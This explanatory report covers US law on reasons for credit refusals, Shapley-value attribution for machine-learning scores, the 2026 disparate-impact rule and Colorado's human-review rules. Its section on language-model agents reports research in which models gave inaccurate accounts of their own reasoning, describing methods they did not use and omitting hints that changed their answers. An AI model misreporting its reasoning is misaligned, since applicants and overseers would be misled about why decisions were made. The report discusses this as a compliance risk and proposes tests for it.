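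The notice must identify the lender, state the action, summarize the ban on credit discrimination and name the responsible federal agency. If the lender leaves out the reasons, it must tell the applicant that she can get them within 30 days if she asks within 60, and name a person or office to contact. That contact must supply the reasons but need not reconsider the loan. Business applicants with revenue above $1 million receive written reasons only if they request them in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its notices and reasons orally.

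An online marketplace may pass one application to several lenders. If the applicant accepts no offer, every lender that refused her must give her notice. The lenders may share a letter, but it must identify each lender's reasons.

### What the reasons must contain

The regulation requires the lender to give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or referring vaguely to the lender's standards, is not enough. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

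The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders often treat four as the standard, though they may give fewer or more. The commentary also prohibits lenders that use a scoring system from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If five factors contributed about equally, listing all five goes against the advice but is safer than omitting one.

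A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The standard is therefore accuracy, and an applicant can receive a true and lawful reason without learning what the lender recorded about her or how much would have to change.

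How the lender reached its decision determines where the reasons must come from. The commentary distinguishes credit scoring from judgmental systems, in which a person weighs the file, and also covers combinations of the two.

| How the lender refused the application | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|
| A scoring system alone | Factors the system actually scored |
| A person's judgement alone | Factors that person actually reviewed |
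| The applicant failed the score, so nobody looked further | Scored factors only |
| The applicant passed the score, then an underwriter refused | Factors the underwriter reviewed, even if the system had also scored them |
| The score fell in a grey band, then an underwriter refused | Both stages, preferably with no more than four reasons in all |
| A rule required automatic denial, for example after a bankruptcy | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

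A lender that combines methods therefore has to record which stage produced each refusal. If its letter-writing software receives only the final result, it may give an applicant's weakest scorecard factors as the reasons for refusal even though the applicant passed the scorecard.

### The separate notice about a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice with different contents when a refusal rests even partly on a credit bureau's report. The lender must disclose the numerical credit score it used and related details, including the main factors that lowered that score. It must give the bureau's contact details and explain that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. It must also tell the applicant that she may get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors with the bureau.

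The two laws can produce different lists. The credit report list gives up to four factors behind the credit score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The Regulation B list gives the reasons for the lender's decision. A bureau score might be low because of a new account, while the lender refused the loan mainly because the applicant had just changed jobs. Under the commentary, providing the first list does not satisfy the duty to provide the second, and neither does merely stating that the lender used a credit report.

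Applicants have weaker rights to information from other outside sources. If a lender refuses consumer credit because of something an employer told it, the lender must tell the applicant that she can ask about it in writing. If she asks, the lender must disclose only the "nature of the information". This could matter when an AI agent gathers facts from many places, since the applicant has no automatic right to a free copy of what it found.

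The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to some approvals. If a lender uses a credit report to offer someone materially worse terms than many of its other customers get, it must generally tell her so. She can then check the report for errors, although the lender doesn't have to give its specific reasons for the terms.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender's scorecard has seven factors and a minimum passing score of 200, and she scores 184. The lender must decide which factors were the principal reasons for refusing her.

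The commentary names two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group, and list the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The reference group is applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum in one method, and all applicants in the other. The numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the minimum | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
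|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 48 | 45 | +3 | 60 | −12 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 22 | 30 | −8 | 41 | −19 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 24 | −12 | 26 | −14 |
| Debt relative to income | 35 | 36 | −1 | 40 | −5 |
| Age of the car | 15 | 24 | −9 | 22 | −7 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 26 | +4 | 28 | +2 |
| Length of residence | 22 | 18 | +4 | 20 | +2 |
| **Total** | **184** | **203** | **−19** | **237** | **−53** |

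Compared with applicants who barely passed, her largest shortfalls are in time in her job, the age of the car and her card balances. Debt relative to income comes fourth, but a one-point gap is hardly a principal reason, so a careful lender would list only the first three. Compared with all applicants, the order is card balances, time in her job, payment history and the age of the car.

Payment history appears only on the second list because she did slightly better on it than people who narrowly got the loan. Both lists are lawful, so what counts as a principal reason depends partly on which comparison the lender picks. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either.

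Neither list shows her the quickest route to approval. She missed the cutoff by 16 points. Raising her card-balance points to the average for all applicants would add 19, enough to pass. Staying in her job until her points for it reached the average would add only 14, leaving her at 198, yet the first method lists her job first. A lender could run this calculation and include the result in the letter, but Regulation B does not require it.

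### Attributing a machine-learning score

On a scorecard, each factor has its own points. A machine-learning model may instead combine factors, so that a new job matters a great deal for someone with high card balances but not at all for someone without them. A separate calculation then has to divide the model's score among the factors.

A common way to do this uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The calculation starts from a baseline, such as a typical applicant, and replaces the baseline's facts with the real applicant's facts one at a time, recording how far each replacement moves the score. Because the order can affect the result, it averages over every possible order:

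contribution of a factor = average over all orders of (score after replacing it − score before)

The Shapley contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. For a scorecard, if the baseline is the average of a reference group, they equal the differences in the table above. Shapley values therefore extend a method the commentary already accepts, and they also depend on the comparison group.

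Interactions between factors make that dependence more serious. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only from applicants who have both high card balances and a new job. If an applicant with both is compared with a baseline of low balances and a long-held job, the calculation attributes the whole drop to whichever fact it replaces second. Averaging the two orders assigns 20 points to each factor, so the letter would list both.

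Now suppose the baseline is someone with high balances and many years in the same job, perhaps because most applicants near the cut-off have high balances. Replacing the applicant's time in her job with the baseline's removes the 40-point deduction, while replacing her balances changes nothing because the baseline's are also high. The letter would then list only time in current job, even though she could have avoided the entire deduction by paying down her cards, which she can do much sooner than she can build up years with an employer.

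The commentary is of little help here. Its two methods compare each factor's score with an average, but in this model neither factor has a score of its own. A lender using the model can't run either method, so it can't easily show that its results are "substantially similar" to those the method would give.

Correlated facts cause another difficulty. Some versions of the calculation estimate missing facts from known ones. If postcode predicts income, learning an applicant's postcode changes the expected score even when the model gives postcode no weight. Postcode can then appear as a reason for a refusal that did not depend on it, which would breach the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. Other versions fill in missing facts at random from other applicants. This avoids that error but tests the model on unrealistic applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of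 credit history.

The number of inputs can also affect which reasons the lender gives. A model might use a dozen measures of card use, each with a small contribution. If the lender ranks them separately, none may reach the top four, but if it first adds them together, card use could be the main reason for the refusal. A lender should decide how to group inputs before it sees individual results, so that staff can't choose the version that looks best in a letter.

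None of this makes machine learning unlawful in lending. A lender can restrict a model so that each factor contributes separately, or allow only a few interactions that its staff can inspect. It can also test whether the stated reasons are accurate by improving the listed factors for a sample of refused applicants and rerunning the model. If the scores barely change, the reasons in the refusal letters are probably wrong.

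### When a language-model agent gives the reasons

A language model can write a much clearer refusal letter than a scorecard can. But it generates the explanation as further text, which may not describe the process that produced the refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives good grounds for caution about a model's explanation of its own reasoning. The paper traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

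Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so readers could not take detail as a sign that an explanation was honest.

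Both experiments used older models, and neither concerned lending. Newer models may give more faithful explanations, but a lender can't assume so, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons in each refusal letter. Suppose an AI agent reads an application, bank statements and emails, refuses the loan and writes "insufficient income". The applicant's college or the tone of her emails might have led to the refusal without appearing in the explanation.

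The lender can test the reasons given in a refusal letter by changing one fact in the application at a time. If the agent still refuses after the lender doubles the stated income, income was probably not the main reason. If the agent approves after the lender changes only the name of the college, the letter left something out. The lender would need to repeat each test because a language model can give different answers to the same file. The lender would also need to record the model version and instructions it used.

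It is also unclear how Regulation B would classify such an agent. To count as statistically sound, a scoring system must draw on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, and the lender must validate it regularly. Regulation B treats every other way of evaluating applicants as judgmental. That would include a general-purpose language model that nobody has validated on loan outcomes. However, the commentary on judgmental systems requires reasons based on what "the person making the decision" reviewed, and in this case no person makes the decision. The general duty to describe the factors actually considered would still apply.

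The classification also determines how a lender may use age. In 1976 Congress allowed lenders to score age, but only in statistically sound systems. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness. An agent that reads a birth date on a driving licence may use it in ways the lender can't easily limit or detect.

A safer design keeps the agent out of the decision. The agent extracts income, job dates and debts from the documents, and a validated scorecard makes the decision and selects the reasons for it. The agent then turns those reasons into readable prose. The agent can still misread a payslip, but the lender can check an extracted figure against the document far more easily than it can check the agent's explanation of its own judgement.

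### The withdrawn guidance and the law that remains

The CFPB explained in two circulars how it interpreted existing law as applying to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender must still give specific reasons for a refusal even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify them. It also warns that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that those methods are accurate.

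The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) says that lenders may not choose the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms if it does not describe the real one. In an extract that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the circular gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references. That lender should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the form's broader "insufficient credit references".

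In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular. It is less clear whether it also withdrew the 2023 circular, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, does not include in its list of eight withdrawn documents on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

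NCLC (2025) points out that withdrawing the circulars did not change the statute, the regulation or the official commentary, and that the CFPB did not criticize the reasoning of any particular document. The circulars never had the force of law. The commentary still requires reasons to describe the factors actually scored, and it contains no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't explain its model's refusals is therefore in the same legal position as before, though it now has less to fear from the CFPB, which also announced that it was reducing enforcement and largely leaving it to others.

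### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

The CFPB made a larger change on 22 April 2026, when it issued a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. This liability, also called the effects test, applies to a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well.

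Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the section on adverse action notices among the parts that the rule left untouched. But the rule affects what an applicant can do with those reasons. A student might learn that a lender refused her because of the default rate at her college. Before the rule, she could have challenged that factor under Regulation B if it disproportionately excluded Black applicants, without proving that the lender meant to exclude them.

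The new commentary still covers neutral criteria that stand in for race or another protected trait, if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. A machine-learning model can find such a stand-in without anyone at the lender intending it. Refusal letters won't reveal this, because each applicant sees only her own reasons. Detecting it requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, which the effects test gave lenders a legal reason to do.

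That reason has not disappeared altogether. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans, and some states' laws may allow them for other credit. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders of the state's own law. Another CFPB rule, issued on 1 May 2026, removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Outsiders will find it harder to check those reasons for patterns.

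Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in the federal district court in Washington on 27 May. They did not ask the court to block the rule while the case proceeds, and the parties will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. As of early December, the rule remains in force.

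The main dispute is over the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law's text refers to the consequences of an action as well as the motive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similarly clear phrase, and Consumer Finance Monitor thinks the Court may well side with the CFPB. NCLC answers that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, wording it connects to the Court's early employment cases, and that Congress had those cases in mind. For about 50 years, regulators also read the Act as allowing disparate-impact claims. The history favours the challengers, but the text alone is a closer call, so lenders would be unwise to abandon their testing while the cases continue.

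### Massachusetts and Earnest Operations

States can enforce the duty to explain even when the CFPB does not. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest Operations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement is not a court ruling.

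The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, describes how a drop-down menu led to inaccurate reasons for credit refusals. Employees who declined an application chose up to three reasons from the menu. Earnest's models scored applicants on their college's default rate, its rank and the type of degree, but some versions of the menu did not include all of these factors. When the right reason was missing, employees picked another one.

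Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes it produced none, and an employee had to work out, "without insight" into the cause, why the scoring model had declined the applicant. This review could not make the letter accurate, because the employee had no more information than the software that had failed to produce a reason.

The case also covered decisions by Earnest's underwriters, who until 2018 could in practice override the model on both approval and price, although written policy required senior sign-off. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. An underwriter might, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes received different outcomes, and that internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases. It also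 alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly to replicate these decisions, which would have carried the inconsistency into that model.

Earnest agreed to use interpretable models for credit decisions and to ensure that every reason on every notice can be validated. It must also keep a record of each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction. These terms are stricter than Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons but does not specify a type of model. They bind only Earnest, but they are a useful specification for any lender that wants to be able to defend the reasons in its refusal notices.

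Massachusetts brought the case under its own consumer protection act, treating breaches of federal credit law as unfair or deceptive practices. The 2026 rule weakens the allegation that the college default rate had a disparate impact in breach of the federal act, because the CFPB now reads the act as not covering disparate impact. However, the state also alleged that the practice was unfair in its own right. The rules behind the allegations about inaccurate notices have not changed, so other states with similar consumer laws could bring the same allegations today.

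### Reasons compared with a human reviewer

A duty to explain is easier to apply at scale than review by a person, because a lender can generate reasons for every refusal at little cost, whereas careful review takes time and money for each file. Earnest's underwriters also show that a reviewer may be less consistent than the model she corrects. A lender that must be able to name the factors behind a refusal also has an incentive not to use ones it would be embarrassed to put in a letter.

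How much a reason helps the applicant depends on what went wrong. Suppose the woman in the worked example lost points because the lender recorded her car as a 2009 model instead of a 2019. The reason "Age of automobile" may prompt her to check, but the letter doesn't have to include the year the lender used, so she may conclude that the lender is strict about cars. A reviewer with the sales document could quickly fix the mistake. If the error is in her credit report, she can get the report free and dispute it with the bureau, although the federal notice rules don't require the lender to reopen her application afterwards.

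The stated reasons for a refusal help an applicant much less when the data are correct but misleading. She may have spent only four months in her job because a competitor hired her at twice the salary. "Time in current job" is then an accurate reason for a poor decision, and no federal rule requires the lender to have a person hear her explanation. A reviewer with authority to depart from the score could take her new salary into account. Colorado's new law and European law both add a right to human review in some credit cases.

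Stated reasons and human review also both fail if neither is based on what the model did. An inaccurate refusal letter leads the applicant to correct the wrong thing, and a reviewer who relies on the same explanation will look in the wrong place too. A lender that has to choose which to fund first will probably get more from validating the reasons, because human review can't do much good without accurate ones. But an applicant whose circumstances the model handles badly still needs someone who can change the decision, even if the stated reason is accurate.

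## Human review when the customer asks for it

From 1 January 2027, a lender whose model rejects a Colorado resident's application must usually let the applicant ask a person to reconsider. The requirement comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the 2024 AI act that xAI challenged in court. Federal credit law does not give applicants this right. The new act passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the General Assembly's official bill summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

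The act allows firms to let software make decisions. It defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The act's duties apply to decisions about lending, insurance, health care, housing, jobs, education and essential government services.

### Who has to offer a review

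Most insurers do not have to offer human review on request under Colorado's new act, even though the act lists insurance among the decisions it covers. Colorado has a separate law on insurers' use of outside data, algorithms and predictive models. An insurer subject to that law counts as complying with the whole new act "in the practice of insurance", so a driver rejected by a car insurer's model gains no right to human review. An insurer that does not qualify for this treatment must send the act's disclosure after a refusal. It is unclear whether the insurer must also provide a review, because the disclosure has to explain the right to one but the clause on insurers does not mention that right.

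Health plans and most health care providers are exempt, except when they act as employers, because they are "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. HB 26-1139, Colorado's clinician-review law, therefore still governs a refused knee scan. As a small exception, hospitals that use software to decide who gets discounted care must tell patients how to request human review "where applicable".

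The act does not exempt banks. It excuses them from disclosures that federal law prohibits, and it lets them use their federal refusal notice if they add what Colorado requires. A national bank could still argue that federal banking law displaces the act. The act sets no minimum size, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it covers nonprofits, so a small credit union has the same duties as a large bank. The right therefore matters mainly for credit decisions, rather than for coverage or insurance decisions.

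Even in credit, the act does not cover every refusal. It excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, including identity verification, and to money-laundering controls. If a fraud filter mistakes an honest applicant for an impostor and blocks her application, the lender can argue that it owes her neither a disclosure nor a review. She may need human review more than an applicant with a low credit score does, because a person who checked her passport could correct the mistake in minutes.

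### When software "materially influences" a decision

A lender must provide the disclosure and the review only if its software "materially influences" the decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking, recommending or narrowing the options. A scorecard with a cutoff plainly qualifies. Clerical uses, such as copying an address from the form into the loan file, don't count.

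The act treats tools that summarize differently from tools that recommend. If an underwriter uses a program solely to summarize, organize, translate or present information for her own review, the program is not ADMT. A second exclusion covers summaries for human review, as long as the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, prediction or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The reason seems to be that a reviewer can accept a recommendation without forming her own view, which she can't do with a summary.

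The distinction is easy to apply, but it doesn't always reflect how much the agent influences the decision. Suppose an AI agent condenses 80 pages of bank statements into one page and leaves out the applicant's second income. The underwriter refuses the loan because of that omission, even though the agent recommended nothing. The words "solely" and "other inference" limit what counts as a summary somewhat. A summary that describes her income as "unstable" contains an inference, and an agent that ends its page with "suggest decline" clearly does more than summarize. But a lender can leave the act's scope by turning off the recommendation and keeping the summary, while its underwriters still learn about the applicant from the agent's page.

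The act left further detail to the attorney general. His department filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, issued an interim draft on 6 October and adopted rules on 19 November. The adopted rules were not yet formally final as of 3 December, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's account of what the rules mean for hiring.

In August, the department asked the public to choose between two tests for when the law covers a tool, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Staney reports that it later settled on a rule that an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends and the firm looks at it before or while deciding.

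The firm can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output". That person also needed enough time, knowledge of the subject and the authority to conduct their own review. A decision that went against the software's output helps the firm's case. In the rules' hiring example, the firm can probably rebut the presumption if a manager interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores, but it cannot if the manager takes the top name on a ranked list.

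If the same test applies to an underwriter, a lender that shows her a score will have to prove that she did her own analysis. If it can, the software is not covered and the applicant has no right to human review after a refusal. The lender can therefore choose whether to have a person analyze the application before a refusal or review it afterward. An applicant may prefer careful underwriting at the start, because she gets it without asking. But the lender may overstate how careful it was, and the applicant would have trouble finding out, because a lender that considers itself outside the act won't send her the disclosure.

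### The disclosure within 30 days

Before using covered software, the lender must tell people that it does so. A prominent notice near the point of application, such as a link on the web form, is enough.

The lender must provide the fuller disclosure within 30 days of an adverse decision. The disclosure must describe the decision in plain language and explain the software's role in it. It must also explain the applicant's rights to correction and review, and how she can find out the software's name, version and developer and what kinds of personal data it used. The lender may withhold trade secrets but must tell her that it has done so.

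An adverse outcome is broader than adverse action in credit law. It includes materially worse terms than similar customers get, if those terms are reasonably likely to limit the person's access to credit. Suppose a lender's model offers a borrower 24% interest when similar borrowers pay 12%, and she accepts. Under Regulation B, there was no adverse action because she accepted the counteroffer, but in Colorado she may still be entitled to the disclosure and to a review of the price.

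The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require much more detail. A firm would have to give the principal reasons for the outcome, identify any inference behind them and disclose the person's score. If the person asked where the data came from, the firm would have to name each source, including any data broker in between. A firm that could not explain how its software influenced the decision would be in breach. The CFPB took a similar position in its 2022 circular, which has been withdrawn.

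Under the August draft, a lender can use its federal adverse action notice to give the explanation Colorado requires, as long as it adds Colorado's instructions and rights and sends the notice within 30 days of the decision. The federal deadline will often come first because it usually runs from the completed application.

The right to correction covers factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can make a lender fix the year of her car but can't demand a better credit score. Under the August draft, if the lender got a fact from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's statement that it is wrong would be enough to have it corrected. If she asked, the lender would then have to run the decision again with the corrected data.

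### What the reviewer must be able to do

The act defines meaningful human review more substantively than most rules on the subject. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, so a call-centre employee who can only resubmit the file to the same model does not qualify. The August draft added that senior managers may not steer the reviewer and that the firm must protect her from retaliation. These additions address cases where a reviewer is formally allowed to overturn a refusal but knows that her manager will complain if she does.

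The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The act does not define the phrase, but in a loan case it presumably means payslips, bank statements and anything else the applicant sends in, not the model's score or an agent's summary of the file. This is the requirement that lets the reviewer catch mistakes the model could not have detected.

The August draft partly undercut this requirement in its example of a refused store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. She does not have to examine the underlying evidence. This is hard to accept because the act's definition includes considering the relevant evidence. The best defence of the example is that the shopper offered nothing new, so there was no further evidence worth reading.

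The reviewer needs training, which in the August draft covers accurate and objective decision-making, the information that the software considers, and enough of the subject to recognize when more evidence would help. Reviewers need more expertise when the harm is greater, so a mortgage refusal requires a more knowledgeable reviewer than a store card refusal.

The reviewer may not "default to the system output". This is the hardest element to prove or disprove. A reviewer who confirms 97 refusals out of 100 may be rubber-stamping them, or the model may have been right 97 times. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, which is reasonable but doesn't help in assessing a single confirmed refusal. The draft's requirement to give reasons "specific to the evidence provided" is more useful, because a reviewer who never opened the payslips will find those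 reasons difficult to write.

Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output, including its intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. She has no right to the source code or the model's weights. The software's developer must give the lender documentation, including instructions for human review where applicable. The employees at Earnest Operations who had to guess why a model had declined a student would not meet this requirement, however much authority they had.

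The act's definition does not require the reviewer to be independent of the first decision, but the department's August draft rules did. The draft said that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, which is close to the rule for appeals in self-funded health plans. The department revised its rules twice after August, so a lender should check the adopted text for the wording on independence. The requirement has little effect when software alone refused the loan, because no employee made the first decision. Independence from the team that built or bought the model might matter more, but the August draft did not mention it.

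### Software in the review itself

According to Staney, the adopted rules kept the August draft's wording that ADMT "may not assist" in the review. An AI agent therefore may not score the appeal, recommend an answer or flag doubtful payslips for the reviewer.

It is less clear whether an agent may gather the documents. A tool used solely to organize or summarize information is not ADMT under the act, so a literal reading could allow an agent to collect the payslips, sort them by date and even condense them. That would bring back the problem of the missing second income at the stage meant to correct it. A cautious lender would let the agent fetch the originals but have the reviewer read them herself.

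The ban also has to be consistent with another part of the August draft, which allowed the review to consist of repairing the software and running the decision again if the software had malfunctioned. Running the decision again uses ADMT, so the two provisions are consistent only if "assist" means helping the reviewer reach her judgement and does not include rerunning a repaired system.

### When a firm may decline

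The firm must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The August draft listed seven factors to weigh together:

- the type of review needed
- how much harm the decision does
- whether the harm is reversible
- how much the primary evidence would add
- the firm's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical feasibility
- whether qualified reviewers are available

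The firm would bear the burden of proof and need specific evidence. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. Its example was a property company that relies on software in refusing to renew a low-income tenant's lease. The company could avoid a review only by showing that it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

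Most loans would not meet that description, so lenders would have to argue from the seven factors. Cost may not be a strong argument for a large lender. If it refuses 100,000 applicants a year, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one employee's working year. A small lender has fewer refusals to review but may have no spare underwriter, so it could reasonably cite its size and the availability of reviewers. A large lender that gave the same answer to every request would struggle to produce specific evidence.

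The adopted rules also set out when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A lender planning how it will refuse requests should use the grounds in the adopted rules rather than the August list.

### Loan servicing and debt collection

The August draft defined a financial or lending service as extending credit, moving money, providing deposit or checking accounts, cashing cheques or offering instalment plans. The definition omitted servicing and collection. Yet the same draft included an example of a bank using software to decide which overdue card accounts to send to collections, and required the bank to disclose the decision to the customer.

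PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules resolve the contradiction by expressly including both. This extends the right to an area where federal law requires few notices, because Regulation B excludes many actions on accounts already in default. If a model denies a struggling borrower a lower monthly payment, she may now be able to ask a person to review her circumstances.

Review is also more useful at this stage. The August draft required firms to suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible". A servicer can delay sending an account to collections until someone has read the borrower's letter, whereas a refused loan leaves nothing to suspend.

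### What lenders and business groups objected to

Most of the objections concerned time. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told the department in September that businesses might have two months or less between the final rules and the deadline, which it considered too short to set up the required systems. It argued that even adding a Colorado disclosure to the federal notice would mean changing lending systems, coordinating with third parties and training staff, and that firms would also have to build a review process with qualified people and proper records.

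The gap was 43 days. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the department had planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, almost two weeks before the interim draft's date.

In that draft, the department kept 1 January as the effective date. It said in its cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while firms came into compliance. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement is not binding and does not define an egregious violation. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after publication or, failing that, a written enforcement policy in the rules themselves. It also complained that the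 department had published no estimate of compliance costs.

The Chamber is right that a cover letter gives a lender little to rely on. But the legislature set the date, and the department probably could not have postponed duties written into the act. Lenders have also known since May that they would need a trained reviewer with authority to override. They did learn late how the department would presume material influence and which grounds it would accept for declining a review.

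The Chamber had also criticized the material-influence test. In September, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, asked for objective signs of human involvement that would take a tool outside the law. The adopted list of rebuttal evidence gives firms something similar, though they bear the burden of proof. On 26 October, banking and technology groups also raised a concern about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The option to send a single combined notice for credit refusals partly addresses that concern. At the same hearing stage, EPIC and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules.

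### One refused loan, with dates

The car-loan applicant from the scorecard example scored 184 against a cutoff of 200. Suppose she lives in Colorado, applies in January 2027 and has two complaints. The lender recorded her 2019 car as a 2009 model, and it marked her down for having been in her job only four months, even though the job doubled her salary. The dates below use the adopted deadlines that Staney reports.

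| Date in 2027 | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The lender has her completed application | Federal notice due by 3 February |
| 6 January | The scorecard refuses the loan | Colorado disclosure due by 5 February |
| 11 January | The lender sends one letter that meets both laws | |
| 19 January | She asks for her data, a correction and a human review | The lender must confirm the review request by 29 January |
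| 26 January | The lender sends the data, which show a 2009 car | |
| 28 January | She sends the sales document and her payslips | |
| 12 February | The lender corrects the year and reruns the scorecard | |
| 19 February | A reviewer reads the payslips and approves the loan | Review due by 5 March |

If the newer car is worth ten more points, the correction raises her score to 194, still six short of the 200 she needs for the loan. The scorecard has no field for the reason she changed jobs, so only a person with authority to depart from the score can take the higher salary into account. The act entitles the applicant only to reconsideration, so the reviewer could also have confirmed the refusal, for instance because the new job was a six-month contract.

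She was sensible to make all her requests together. The August draft gave firms 45 days to answer a request for data. If the lender had taken all 45 days and she had waited for its answer before requesting a review, the decision might not have come until 19 April.

A lender can meet every deadline and still be so slow that the process is nearly useless. If it sends its letter on 3 February and the applicant replies that day, the review is due on 20 March, 75 days after she applied. By then the dealer has probably sold the car. AFSA's members would presumably object to a shorter limit, but a review is of little use to the applicant if a lender that can refuse a loan in seconds takes 45 days to read three payslips.

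### If the lender ignores the request

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which treats violations as deceptive trade practices. The applicant cannot sue under it but keeps any claims under other laws. If the attorney general thinks the lender can fix a violation, he must send the lender a notice and allow 60 days to fix it before taking action. He can skip this step if the lender violated the act knowingly or repeatedly, and the requirement expires on 1 January 2030. The lender must keep records showing compliance for at least three years after each decision.

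The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time position. That is too little for the department to routinely inspect lenders' review files, so enforcement will depend on complaints and a few high-profile cases. The court order in xAI's suit may delay even those cases.

### California's narrower test

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology also apply from 1 January 2027, but they are narrower, covering only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this means the business uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or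 change the decision.

These requirements resemble Colorado's definition of a meaningful reviewer, but California uses them to decide whether the law applies. If a lender's underwriter meets them, the lender is not using automated decisionmaking technology under California's regulations and owes the applicant nothing further. Colorado instead starts by presuming that the score the underwriter saw mattered to the decision.

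According to the National Law Review, critics complained that California's proposed definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist a person. The narrower wording California adopted addresses that complaint but gives firms a reason to describe a quick glance at a score as analysis.

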